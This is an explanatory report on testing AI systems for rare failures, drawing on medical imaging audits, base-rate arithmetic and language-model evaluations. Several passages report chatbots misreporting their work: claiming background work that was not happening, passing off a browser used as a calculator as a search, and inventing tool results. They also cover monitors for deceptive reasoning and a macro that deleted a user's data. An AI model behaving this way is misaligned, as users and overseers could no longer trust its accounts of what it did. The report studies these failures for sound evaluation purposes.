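# Testing AI systems on rare and varied failures: test sets, error rates by category, and lessons from medical imaging

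## What are rare, varied failures, and why does one overall score hide them?

Rare, varied failures are errors that an AI system makes in a small share of cases and that take many different forms. A program that reads tissue slides may miss any of dozens of types of cancer, which look different from one another under a microscope. A chatbot may insult a user, give dangerous instructions or describe a web search it never ran. People who test these systems often report one overall number, such as the share of test cases a system gets right. The most common kinds of case largely determine that number, so a system can do badly on a rare kind of case while its score barely changes. The usual remedy is to sort failures into named categories and count the errors in each.

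### A missed cancer and an invented search

Suppose that doctors and an AI system each find 95% of the cancers in a large, well-run comparison. Most of these cancers grow slowly, and a short delay in treatment does little harm. But one in twenty is an aggressive subtype that looks different on the scan, and any delay in treating it drastically shortens the patient's life. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon use this example in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification* to separate average performance from safety. Doctors learn to watch for the dangerous subtype, so they mostly miss mild cancers. The AI system learned from images that all carried the same label, "cancer", and few of them showed the subtype, so its misses may fall mostly there. A system that caught every slow cancer and missed every aggressive one would still score exactly 95%. In the research paper behind the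 example, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues call this pattern hidden stratification, meaning poor performance in a subset of cases that nobody labelled separately.

A real program has shown a milder version. IGUANA sorts slides of colon biopsies into normal and abnormal, and it is meant to report the normal ones without a pathologist looking at them, so nobody would review an abnormal slide that it passed. On slides from an English hospital trust it reached an AUC of 0.98, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen abnormal slide above a randomly chosen normal one about 98% of the time. *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* (Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) examined the 220 abnormal slides that the program missed among those 5,054 slides, about one in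 ten of the abnormal ones. In 88.4% of the 129 cases that the reviewers could assess in full, the patient would have come to no harm, often because another biopsy showed the disease or because the program had missed only a low-risk polyp. But one missed slide held an adenocarcinoma made up mainly of signet-ring cells, a rarer form of the cancer, and Evans and colleagues suggest that its unusual appearance may explain the miss. One slide is weak evidence about signet-ring cancers in general, but this is the miss that a patient would care about most, and the AUC of 0.98 does not reveal it.

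Chatbot failures are just as uneven. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues counted 20 categories of bad behaviour in replies that OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 gave to ChatGPT users in March 2026. In about 35 of every 100,000 replies, the model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. In about 8 of every 100,000, it told the user it was working in the background when it was not. Misstated tool outputs and invented tool results were far more common and came to 207 per 100,000.

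The 20 rates add up to roughly 1,444 per 100,000 replies, and four categories make up 72% of that (made-up facts, false claims of finished work, concealed uncertainty and the misstated tool results). The rate of extremist content rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. That increase adds less than 4 to a total of 1,444, so someone who tracked only the total would have had no reason to investigate.

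### An AI that detects failures and an AI that commits them

The failures IGUANA looks for are cancers, which exist whether or not it flags them, so the evaluator checks its flags against the truth. The chatbot produces the failures itself. To count them, an evaluator needs a grader, a person or model that labels another system's outputs as failures or not, and the grader also makes mistakes.

Testing a detector and grading a chatbot involve the same two errors. A false negative is a real failure that the detector or grader misses, and a false positive is a harmless case that it flags. A test of a detector measures these errors, but in a test of a chatbot they distort the result, because the evaluator wants to know how often the chatbot fails and sees only how often the grader flagged a response. Williams and colleagues used another OpenAI model as their grader and describe their rates as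 outputs of a measurement procedure that they had validated but that may be imperfect.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, contains examples of both false positives and false negatives. On a set of difficult prompts about hate, the share of acceptable replies appeared to fall from 94.3% with GPT-5.4 to 86.8% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the drop to false positives. The grader had marked replies to requests to translate hateful text as failures, although OpenAI's policies permit such translations. OpenAI also found false negatives when it tested the monitor that watches its coding agents. The monitor flagged 97.6% of the time on 21 transcripts that people had labelled as clearly severe, but only 69% of the time on 63 labelled as borderline. How often a grader misses failures therefore depends a good deal on how blatant they are.

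### The measures, on one example

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator tests a detector on 1,300 cases, of which 1,000 are harmless and 300 are failures in five categories, A to E.

| Stratum | Cases | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| Category B | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Category C | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Category D | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Category E | 5 | 2 | 40% |
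| All failures | 300 | 278 | 92.7% |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

A stratum (plural strata) is a subset of the test cases that the evaluator counts and reports separately. The six strata here are the five failure categories and the harmless cases.

Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of real failures that the detector flags. It flagged 278 of 300, or 92.7%, and the 22 it missed are false negatives. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the detector does not flag, which was 980 of 1,000, or 98%. The remaining 2% is the false positive rate. Precision, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, which was 278 of 298, or 93%.

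The 92.7% is a pooled rate, computed over all the categories together. Category A supplies two thirds of the failures and so two thirds of the weight. If the detector had missed all five cases of E, the pooled sensitivity would have dropped only to 92.0%. Five cases are too few to estimate E's rate precisely, so the 40% in the table is a rough guess. The pathology guidance *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* also warns that larger subsets can dominate a measure computed on the whole test set, and that the measure then does not show where a system underperforms.

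*Enhancing the fairness of AI prediction models by Quasi-Pareto improvement* reviewed 48 papers on AI diagnosis of thyroid nodules, and 44 of them gave only the overall score or the score for papillary carcinoma, which makes up 85–95% of thyroid cancers. Such reporting can hide weak results on rare cancers, as one skin-cancer app may illustrate. Its advertised diagnosis rate was 95%, according to Dermatology Times. When Lloyd Steele and colleagues tested it on 116 images of two rare, aggressive skin cancers and some benign growths, its sensitivity was 79.4% and its specificity 37.7%, as HealthDay's *Skin Cancer App Fails to Identify Rare, Aggressive Cancers* (2021) reported. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test was small and an advertised "diagnosis rate" may not measure the same thing as sensitivity.

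### What happens when failures are rare

The invented test set is an enriched test set, meaning that it deliberately contains a larger share of failures (23%) than real use does. Suppose that the prevalence, the share of cases in real use that are failures, is one in 1,000. Each category has its own prevalence, and this figure is the total for all five. Among 100,000 real cases there are then 100 failures and 99,900 harmless cases. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, the detector raises about 93 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones. Precision falls from 93% to about 4%, and a reviewer opens more than 20 alarms for each failure the detector catches.

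Nothing about the detector has changed between the two calculations. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, write the relation as a formula, which in the terms used here is:

precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

When prevalence is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the false positive rate is tiny too. For half of the hypothetical detector's alarms to be real, its false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%. At that rate, it would flag about one of the 1,000 harmless cases in the test, which is too few to confirm the rate with much confidence. The calculation could also be wrong if the five categories occur in different proportions in use than in the test, or if everyday harmless cases are more confusing than the 1,000 in the test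 set.

Caswell and colleagues at Google ran into the problem while collecting web text in hundreds of little-used languages. They give the example of a language with 10,000 pages among 100 billion on the web, and a classifier that finds 99% of those pages with a false positive rate of 0.01%. The classifier would collect 9,900 correct pages but also 10 million wrong ones, as Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026) spell out in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* Less than a tenth of a percent of the collection would be in the right language.

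The results of the group's real crawls were not much better. On test sets, their classifiers scored above 96% for the median language on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. But when people checked the text collected for many of the less common languages, they judged only about 5% of it to be in the right language. Rarity was one of several causes. Half of the text collected as Oromo, a language of East Africa, consisted of English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because the letter sequences in that word are very common in Oromo. Real false positives cluster like this around particular kinds of lookalikes (harmless cases that resemble a failure), and a test set without those lookalikes gives a false positive rate that is too low.

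Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly, is misleading when failures are rare. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, the invented detector is right on 98.0% of cases, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right on 99.9% and miss every failure. Dent and colleagues describe the same effect with languages, where getting a very rare language completely wrong would barely change overall accuracy. On an enriched test set, accuracy also depends on how many harmless cases the evaluator happened to include. The invented detector scores 96.8% with 1,000 harmless cases, and at the same error rates it would score 97.8% with 10,000.

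The base-rate problem also affects chatbot testing, because the grader makes mistakes. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce 10 flags per 100,000 even if the chatbot never misbehaved. Only 8 replies per 100,000 were flagged for falsely claiming background work, so the grader's false positive rate for that category must have been lower than this, but the count alone cannot show whether most of the 8 were real. For a more common behaviour, false positives and missed cases may roughly cancel out. AEI, a US think tank, reports figures from OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 in which a monitor for deceptive reasoning had 81% precision and 84% recall, and the rate of deceptive reasoning was 2.1% of responses. If 2.1% is the share that the monitor flagged, and if both error figures hold in that traffic, the true rate is about 2.0%. The two rates are close only because the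 monitor's precision and recall happen to be similar, which may not be the case for other graders.

### Three difficulties

One difficulty is that random samples contain few rare failures. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, an evaluator sampling at random would have to collect and label 300,000 cases to find 300 failures, and only about five of those would belong to category E. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, written about vessels, drones and robots, describes the same problem: random testing can use most of its budget on uneventful scenarios. Even large samples can miss very rare failures. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, graded about 100,000 replies per model and note that a failure must occur in about three replies per 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing even once. OpenAI says its larger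 simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

The cases also differ from one another. An evaluator can learn a lot about category A from two hundred examples of it and perhaps nothing about category E, so a large test set can still test most of its categories poorly. Some failures have no category when testing begins. Using a browser as a calculator first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues treat it as a new kind of misbehaviour that an audit had to discover before anyone could count it.

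The third difficulty arises when evaluators make up for the scarcity of failures by searching for them. Cases picked because they are difficult, or because earlier systems got them wrong, are not a random sample of use, so the failure rate on them is not a real-world rate. For example, GPT-5.5 gave unacceptable replies to 17.8% of OpenAI's hard prompts about harassment. On conversations broadly representative of ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated the rate at 0.056% of replies, about 320 times lower.

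## How do evaluators decide which failure categories to test?

Evaluators can choose failure categories before testing, based on what they know of the task, or afterwards, based on the system's errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used three methods to try both approaches on medical images in their hidden-stratification paper, posted in 2019 and published in 2020. In the first, an expert writes a fuller list of subclasses and labels the test cases with it. In the second, an expert looks for patterns in the system's mistakes. In the third, a program sorts the cases into groups and picks out the groups with the most errors. All three need extra labels only on the test set, which is usually much smaller than the training set.

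### Listing subclasses in advance

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the first method schema completion, because the expert fills in the missing parts of the labelling scheme. They applied it to a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The network found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in the test set. A radiologist then labelled every fracture by location and appearance. Sensitivity was 99.7% for the most common type, which made up half of the cases. It was 91.1% for the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% for the 38 fractures that were subtle on the image. These rates imply that the network missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them cervical, although only 13% of all the fractures were cervical.

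If a list of subclasses is written in advance, a professional body can agree on it, so that different developers report the same ones. But the list contains only what its author thought of, new treatments and diseases can make it out of date, and nobody can label everything. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, notes that failures often come to light only after audits by tumour grade, stage, tissue type, treatment status, specimen type or scanner. With just three options for each of those six attributes, there are 729 combinations, and most would contain no cases in a test set of ordinary size.

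Subclasses also overlap, which makes it hard to tell which of them causes the errors. If one kind of tumour is more common in older patients, a system that often misses that tumour will seem to make errors because of age. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* tried to separate such effects in breast X-rays. Networks were more likely to miss an abnormality when the image showed architectural distortion (tissue pulled out of its normal pattern), even after adjusting for breast density, race and age. Race had no significant association of its own with missed abnormalities.

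### Looking for patterns in the errors

In error auditing, an expert reads the false positives and false negatives and looks for what they have in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this with a network that reproduced a well-known chest X-ray system. The images came from CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. The radiologist who read the errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. A radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax case in the test set had a drain.

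They compared the two groups by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the ranking measure on which IGUANA reached 0.98. A detector gives each image a score and flags the images above a chosen threshold, and the ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. For pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the cases had drains, the overall figure mostly described patients with drains. Precision was 90% with a drain and 60% without.

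The detector had probably learned to recognise the chest drain, which is easier to see than the collapsed lung, so it worked worst on untreated patients. They stood to gain most from it, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and is usually out of danger.

None of the 14 labels in CXR14 mentioned drains, and the auditor did not need to think of them in advance. Error auditing also takes less expert labeling than schema completion, since experts label only the subclasses that look suspicious. But someone has to notice the pattern, which is hard when a rare category produces few errors. In the invented detector test earlier in this report, category E had the worst sensitivity but accounted for only three of the 22 misses. An auditor could easily assume those three were unrelated.

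### Letting a program group the cases

Clustering relies less on what the auditor happens to notice. Just before giving its answer, a network represents the image as a long list of numbers, and images that it treats alike have similar lists. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues sorted the test cases into two to five groups with similar lists, then compared a group with many errors against a group with few. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of the cases in the high-error group had a drain, against 84% in the low-error group. Someone comparing the two groups would have had a good chance of noticing the difference.

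The clustering method failed on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only as normal or abnormal. The network's AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, but the high-error and low-error groups contained almost the same share of hardware (29% and 26%) and of degenerative disease (12% and 8%). Clustering can separate only the subclasses that the network represents differently. The experimenters also ignored groups of 100 cases or fewer, so a category as small as the 38 subtle hip fractures could not have appeared as its own group.

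Jarvis's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes OODSelect, a different kind of automatic search that MIT researchers have since built. It takes thousands of models trained on data from one setting, such as a hospital, and looks for cases in a second setting on which the models that did best in the first setting do worst. The best model from the first setting could be the worst on 6% to 75% of the new data. The search requires correct labels from the second setting, and a person still has to work out what the selected cases have in common.

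### A network that held up in every subgroup

One network can have a weakness on a hidden stratum that other networks don't share. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial chest X-ray system whose developers had trained it on 124 labelled findings, including chest drains. Three specialist radiologists checked 2,557 examinations for simple pneumothorax and for tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form in which trapped air pushes the organs in the chest to one side. The system's AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax.

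Seah and colleagues then recalculated the AUC for four subgroups: patients without a drain, those without fractures, those without air under the skin, and those who were not upright during the X-ray. They had decided that a drop of more than 0.05 would matter clinically, and they could rule out a drop that large in all four subgroups for both forms. The AUC dropped most for patients who were not upright, and posture was the only one of the four features that the developers had not labelled in training. This fits the idea that detailed labels keep a network from learning shortcuts, although a collapsed lung is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

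The study is stronger evidence that the network avoided the chest-drain failure than of why it did. It included no comparison network trained on coarse labels, and the system was so accurate overall that there was little room for a gap in accuracy. The test images came from the same population as the training images, and only 49 patients had a tension pneumothorax. The corresponding author worked for the company that sells the system, though Oakden-Rayner was also a co-author. At most, the study shows that a network can avoid the chest-drain failure and that an evaluator has to label the drains to find out whether it did.

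### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, combined listing and error auditing in one five-step procedure, adapted from a general framework for auditing AI systems. Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, applied the procedure to a hip-fracture detector developed on the Adelaide X-rays.

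During scoping, the auditor writes down what the system is for, what good it should do, and which outcomes would be unacceptable. The hip-fracture detector was meant to find fractures in emergency patients so that the hospital could admit them and operate sooner, and order fewer extra scans.

During mapping, the auditor traces a patient's path through the clinic, lists what could go wrong at each point, and ranks the risks by how severe they are, how often they would occur and how easily staff would notice them. In the hip-fracture audit, severity ran from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The auditor left out ease of detection because staff could not easily have noticed most of the errors. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the resulting score as a measure of safety. It is meant to rank the risks,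 which helps the auditor decide which subclasses are worth labelling.

The auditor gathers the test data, the results of earlier tests, and descriptions of the training data, which may show that it includes few patients of some kinds. Access to the program's code is useful but rarely available, and running new cases through the system gives most of the same benefit.

The hip-fracture detector was wrong on 10 of 400 images, or 2.5%. The auditor first checked subgroups chosen in advance (sex, age, and the type and location of the fracture) and found no worrying gap. The auditor then read the ten errors and noticed that several showed abnormal bones, which was not one of the chosen subgroups. A search of all 400 images found six with Paget's disease, which disturbs bone growth, or with a badly deformed hip joint. The detector was wrong on three of the six. Auditors can also look for worst cases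 by altering the input. Researchers did this with a COVID-19 detector and found that markers on the X-ray and the position of the patient's shoulders could mislead it.

**Reflection.** The auditor decides what to do about the failures. Developers can retrain the system or change its threshold, and a hospital can add human checks, exclude some patients or stop using it. For the hip-fracture detector, the proposal was to monitor patients with deformed hips and exclude them if further cases confirmed the problem. Liu and colleagues caution that such exclusions can leave some groups with worse care.

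The hospital an image comes from can also be a hidden stratum. Oakden-Rayner ran the detector, with its threshold unchanged, on 81 images from Stanford University's hospital, and sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. The AUC fell only from 0.994 to 0.98, so the detector still almost always ranked fractures above healthy hips, but its threshold no longer suited the images. Testing subgroups of the Adelaide images could not have revealed this problem.

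### Hazard lists and unlisted failures in language models

For language models, the usual equivalent of schema completion is a fixed list of hazards. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, released version 1.0 of its AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024 with twelve categories, including violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, hate, privacy, suicide and self-harm, and specialised advice such as medical or legal advice. A fixed list lets evaluators compare many models by the same criteria. Like the radiologist's list, however, it misses failures that aren't on it. For example, a chatbot that pretends to be working in the background would pass in all twelve categories.

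An evaluator can add a category called "other" for failures that fit none of the named categories. The rate for "other" is hard to interpret by itself because it mixes unrelated failures, and two models can have the same rate for quite different reasons. The category is more useful for finding new kinds of failure. When the evaluator reads the cases in it and finds several similar ones, they can name that kind of failure and start counting it separately. This works only if the grader recognises failures that nobody described to it, and a grader told to look for twelve hazards may well miss a thirteenth.

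*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used people's reactions to search for failures that were not already on a list. A reasoning model searched past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for those in which the user's mood got worse. It then checked whether something ChatGPT did wrong could explain the change, and grouped the failures it found into themes. The procedure resembles an error audit followed by clustering, except that the user's frustration, rather than a label, indicates where an error may be.

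A list might well omit some of these failures. ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help when it could have done the next step. After an ambiguous request, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, and the user lost data. It also helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry. Another failure, promising to work in the background, is among the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues later counted. To check the method, Sheahan compared the themes for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 and found differences that users and OpenAI's own tests had already reported, such as GPT-5's cooler tone.

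Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. They are a good place to look, but most breaches probably occur in other conversations. For example, if the mood worsened in a tenth of all conversations, and these were twice as likely as the rest to contain a breach, they would include only about 18% of the conversations with breaches. The search is also likely to be weakest for failures that users enjoy, such as flattery or a wrong answer they hoped to hear. Results depend on the quality of the judging model too. On a test set with human labels, GPT-5 found real failures more reliably than OpenAI's earlier reasoning models o3 and o1.

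### Patterns that arise by chance

When evaluators derive categories from reading errors, they risk mistaking chance patterns for real ones, because any set of errors will have something in common if they check enough features. Categories written in advance largely avoid this risk. Suppose an evaluator checks 20 independent features unrelated to the errors, and counts a feature as a finding if an association with the errors as strong as the one observed would arise by chance at most 5% of the time. The evaluator has a 64% chance of at least one false finding.

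The abnormal bones in the hip-fracture audit show how hard it can be to judge such a pattern. If someone had picked six of the 400 images at random, the chance of including three or more of the ten errors would have been about one in 4,600. That small probability is not conclusive, because the auditor chose the feature after seeing the errors, and nobody can count the other features the auditor might have noticed instead. Liu and colleagues therefore treat subgroup results as leads that an evaluator should confirm on a large enough sample.

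*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) turned this advice into JANUS, a procedure for language models. The evaluator first fixes a list of yes/no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long. If the evaluator got the idea for a property from errors, those errors must come from other questions. The evaluator then splits the test questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, JANUS subtracts the model's error rate on discovery questions without the property from its error rate on those with it.

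To find out how large a gap can arise by chance, JANUS makes decoys. It takes a real property and shuffles its yes and no labels among the questions, so that the same number of questions carry a "yes" but the labels no longer have anything to do with the errors. It then sets a minimum gap by comparing how many decoys and how many real properties exceed it:

estimated share of false findings = (share of decoys above the minimum × number of real properties) / number of real properties above the minimum

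Suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 4 of 200 decoys exceed some minimum. Since 2% of the decoys passed, about 0.2 of the 10 real properties would be expected to pass by chance, which is about 3% of the 6 that did. JANUS uses the lowest minimum at which this estimated share is no more than 10%. The properties that pass go on to the holdout set, where the gap must have the same direction and be at least ten percentage points.

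Repantis and colleagues tested the procedure on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. They built a test in which the model had to find a project's code in a set of linked tables, and it got 102 of 160 questions right. The error rate was 65% on questions that needed three lookups and 7.5% on those that needed one. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others. Four of the five were combinations that included the longer chain of lookups, so they amount to the same finding. The fifth was a lower error rate when the necessary rows were near the ends of their tables.

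In samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, JANUS confirmed no groups of questions with high error rates. SliceLine, a program that searches for such groups, did report some, including groups in LongBench v2 with error rates of 85% to 93%, compared with about 50% overall. These groups may be real, but a search that keeps the worst results will also overstate their error rates. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, the error-rate gap for one property was 36 points on the discovery questions but only 5 points on the holdout questions.

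The Benjamini–Hochberg correction of 1995 was already a standard remedy for this problem. It ranks the candidates by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. With ten candidates and a limit of 10%, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.01, the second smallest at most 0.02, and so on. The correction accepts every candidate down to the last one that meets its threshold. With the 10% limit and the same holdout check, it confirmed the same six patterns as JANUS and also found nothing on the benchmarks. With a 5% limit, it confirmed two of the six.

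JANUS was worse than Benjamini–Hochberg at avoiding false findings. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained and ran both methods 50,000 times. On the LongBench v2 questions, JANUS confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.5% of the runs, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. The difference was smaller on the other two sets. Increasing the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 reduced JANUS's rate on LongBench v2 from about 8.4% to 3.7%. That is still higher than Benjamini–Hochberg's rate, so it gives no reason to prefer JANUS.

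Avoiding false patterns also means missing real ones. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes. In these simulations, the model was wrong on 40% of ordinary questions, and half of the questions had a property that truly raised that rate.

| Audit simulated | Questions | Properties tested | 5-point gap confirmed | 10-point gap confirmed | 15-point gap confirmed | Gap confirmed about 80% of the time |
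|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookups | 160 | 10 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 7 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 41 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

If a model were wrong 55% of the time on one kind of question and 40% on the rest, an audit of this size would miss the difference at least nine times in ten. The empty results on the two benchmarks therefore do not show that the model's errors there were random.

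More questions would help, but the ten-point minimum would still exclude smaller gaps, some of which matter. In the Adelaide X-rays, the network's sensitivity was about eight points lower for cervical fractures than for all other hip fractures. A radiologist would want to know about that gap, but JANUS would usually have discarded it under this rule.

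## Where do test items come from, and what goes wrong with scraped ones?

Random samples of real use contain too few cases in each failure category, so evaluators collect them from sources such as medical atlases, news reports and user complaints. People chose to publish or report these cases for particular reasons, which makes them differ from the cases a system handles in use. The problem is worst when the failures come from one source and the harmless cases from another, because a system can then score well just by telling the sources apart.

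### Where rare cases collect

| Source | What it supplies | Which cases get in |
|---|---|---|
| Atlases, journals and websites | Examples of many rare conditions | Severe, unusual or textbook cases, often with unconfirmed labels |
| Clinic records | Cases with a confirmed diagnosis | Patients whom doctors chose to investigate |
| Incident databases and news | Harms that actually happened | Failures that someone noticed and found worth reporting |
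| User complaints and reports | Failures from real use, including unlisted kinds | Failures that users notice and mind |
| Prompts shared online | Many inventive attempts to make a model fail | Attempts that worked or amused people |
| Cases written by experts | Any category on demand | What the expert thought of, in the expert's wording |
| Synthetic cases | Large numbers at low cost | What the generator can make and is allowed to make |
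| Failures of earlier models | Difficult cases | Weaknesses of those particular models |

This selection can be strong in journals. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) point out in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* that more interesting, unusual or severe cases of COVID-19 are likely to appear in publications, whereas a detector is most useful early in the disease. News outlets are selective too, and CNN probably would not have covered a $200 fraud. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), a paper on AI-made fakes of real people, cites a CNN report about a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer.

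Evaluators who make their own cases avoid these filters but are limited by what their tools will produce. *DF26* (2026), a test set of AI-generated videos, contains no fake official statements from commercial generators because the platform that provided access to those generators restricted such content. A similar gap is likely in text. If a chatbot refuses the worst requests for harmful test messages, the test will contain too few of the worst messages.

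### From a pile of cases to a test set

Six steps turn such a pile into something an evaluator can use.

1. Record where each case came from, when, and who labelled it. Without this record nobody can check later whether the source explains a result.
2. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates. Copies make a category look larger than it is, and one mistake counts several times.
3. Check whether the system has trained on any of the cases. If it has, the test partly measures memory.
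4. Assign each case to its strata, including its source, before running the system. This guards against categories that merely fit the errors.
5. Collect harmless cases from the same sources as the failures, and include lookalikes. Otherwise the source can give away the answer, and the false positive rate comes out too low.
6. Freeze a held-out part and keep it for the final measurement. This stops developers from tuning the system to the test, and a stored copy survives when websites disappear.

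von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, followed most of this procedure to build a set of harmless lookalikes for deepfake detectors, the programs that try to recognise AI-made images, video and sound. Modern phones process photographs with neural networks, so a detector may mistake an ordinary snapshot for a fake. They began with a large public index of web images and kept those whose embedded data named a phone manufacturer. After they removed duplicates and dead links and balanced the manufacturers, 1,035,208 images remained. But editing software can write a phone's name into a file too, and the pile included logos, maps, paintings and screenshots. Three filters removed another 99,809 images.

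When they downloaded a random 10,000 of the rest, about 8% were already offline. They therefore published the list of images, a digital fingerprint for each image in the sample, every detector's score, and a stored copy of the sample where licences allowed it. The provenance records also show that only 212 of the set's 935,399 images came from phones released in 2021 or later, so the set provides little information about the phones that process photographs most heavily.

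### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source

Early in the pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients but many older chest X-rays. Several groups combined the two and trained detectors that appeared very accurate. To find out what such detectors learn, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a dataset of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). The positive images came from a repository of 408 X-rays of 262 patients, gathered from journal figures and web pages. The negative images came from CXR14, the collection with the chest-drain problem, whose X-rays all come from one US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources was therefore also a difference between the images of patients with and without COVID-19.

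The networks did well on new images from the same two sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish images so that only those on which a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. They checked this because journals tend to print X-rays on which the disease is visible, while the Spanish hospitals had diagnosed patients by laboratory tests, and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs.

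They then mapped which parts of each image influenced the answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the sources. The image edges also influenced the answer. When they swapped the letters between one positive and one negative image, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect. The exact factors mean little because they come from one pair of images. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the odds sharply.

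Collecting both classes from the same region did not solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish data alone, where positives and negatives came from the Valencia area, and again the networks did well on test data from the same source and badly on outside data. The negatives came from one hospital, the positives from several, and the two collections covered different years. "The same source" in step 5 therefore has to mean the same hospitals, equipment and period. Testing on outside data can also miss shortcuts. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so a detector that relied on either might score as well at a new hospital without detecting the disease.

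Roberts and colleagues found the same weakness across the field. They found 2,212 papers from January to October 2020, of which 61 documented their methods well enough for a full review. None of the 61 described a model fit for clinical use. Sixteen used a set of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as controls, so a network could do well by telling children from adults. Most of the sixteen didn't mention the patients' ages. Roberts and colleagues also describe an experiment in which other researchers removed the lungs from the images. A classifier could still identify which dataset an image came from, with an AUC between 0.92 and nearly 1, and could predict a COVID-19 diagnosis with an AUC of 0.68.

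People also combined existing public datasets and released them under new names, producing what Roberts and colleagues call Frankenstein datasets. The makers of one such collection didn't realise that one of the datasets they combined already contained another. Anyone who trains a model on one of the component datasets and tests it on the whole collection will be testing it on X-rays from its training set. In one of the 61 papers, the supposedly independent test set included both datasets used to train the detector. Step 1 would have caught this, and step 2 probably would have too.

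Later researchers turned the experiment without lungs into routine checks. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate positives from negatives, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled early in the pandemic, contained both shortcuts, while three collections curated by medical professionals contained neither. These tests can rule out only the shortcuts they check for. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses a broader check, "Name That Dataset!", which trains a classifier to identify the collection an image belongs to. It applies the check to 655,176 X-rays from the four largest public collections. Newer network designs don't remove the need for such checks. *Look What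 the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites tests across four chest X-ray collections in which no design held up consistently when the data changed.

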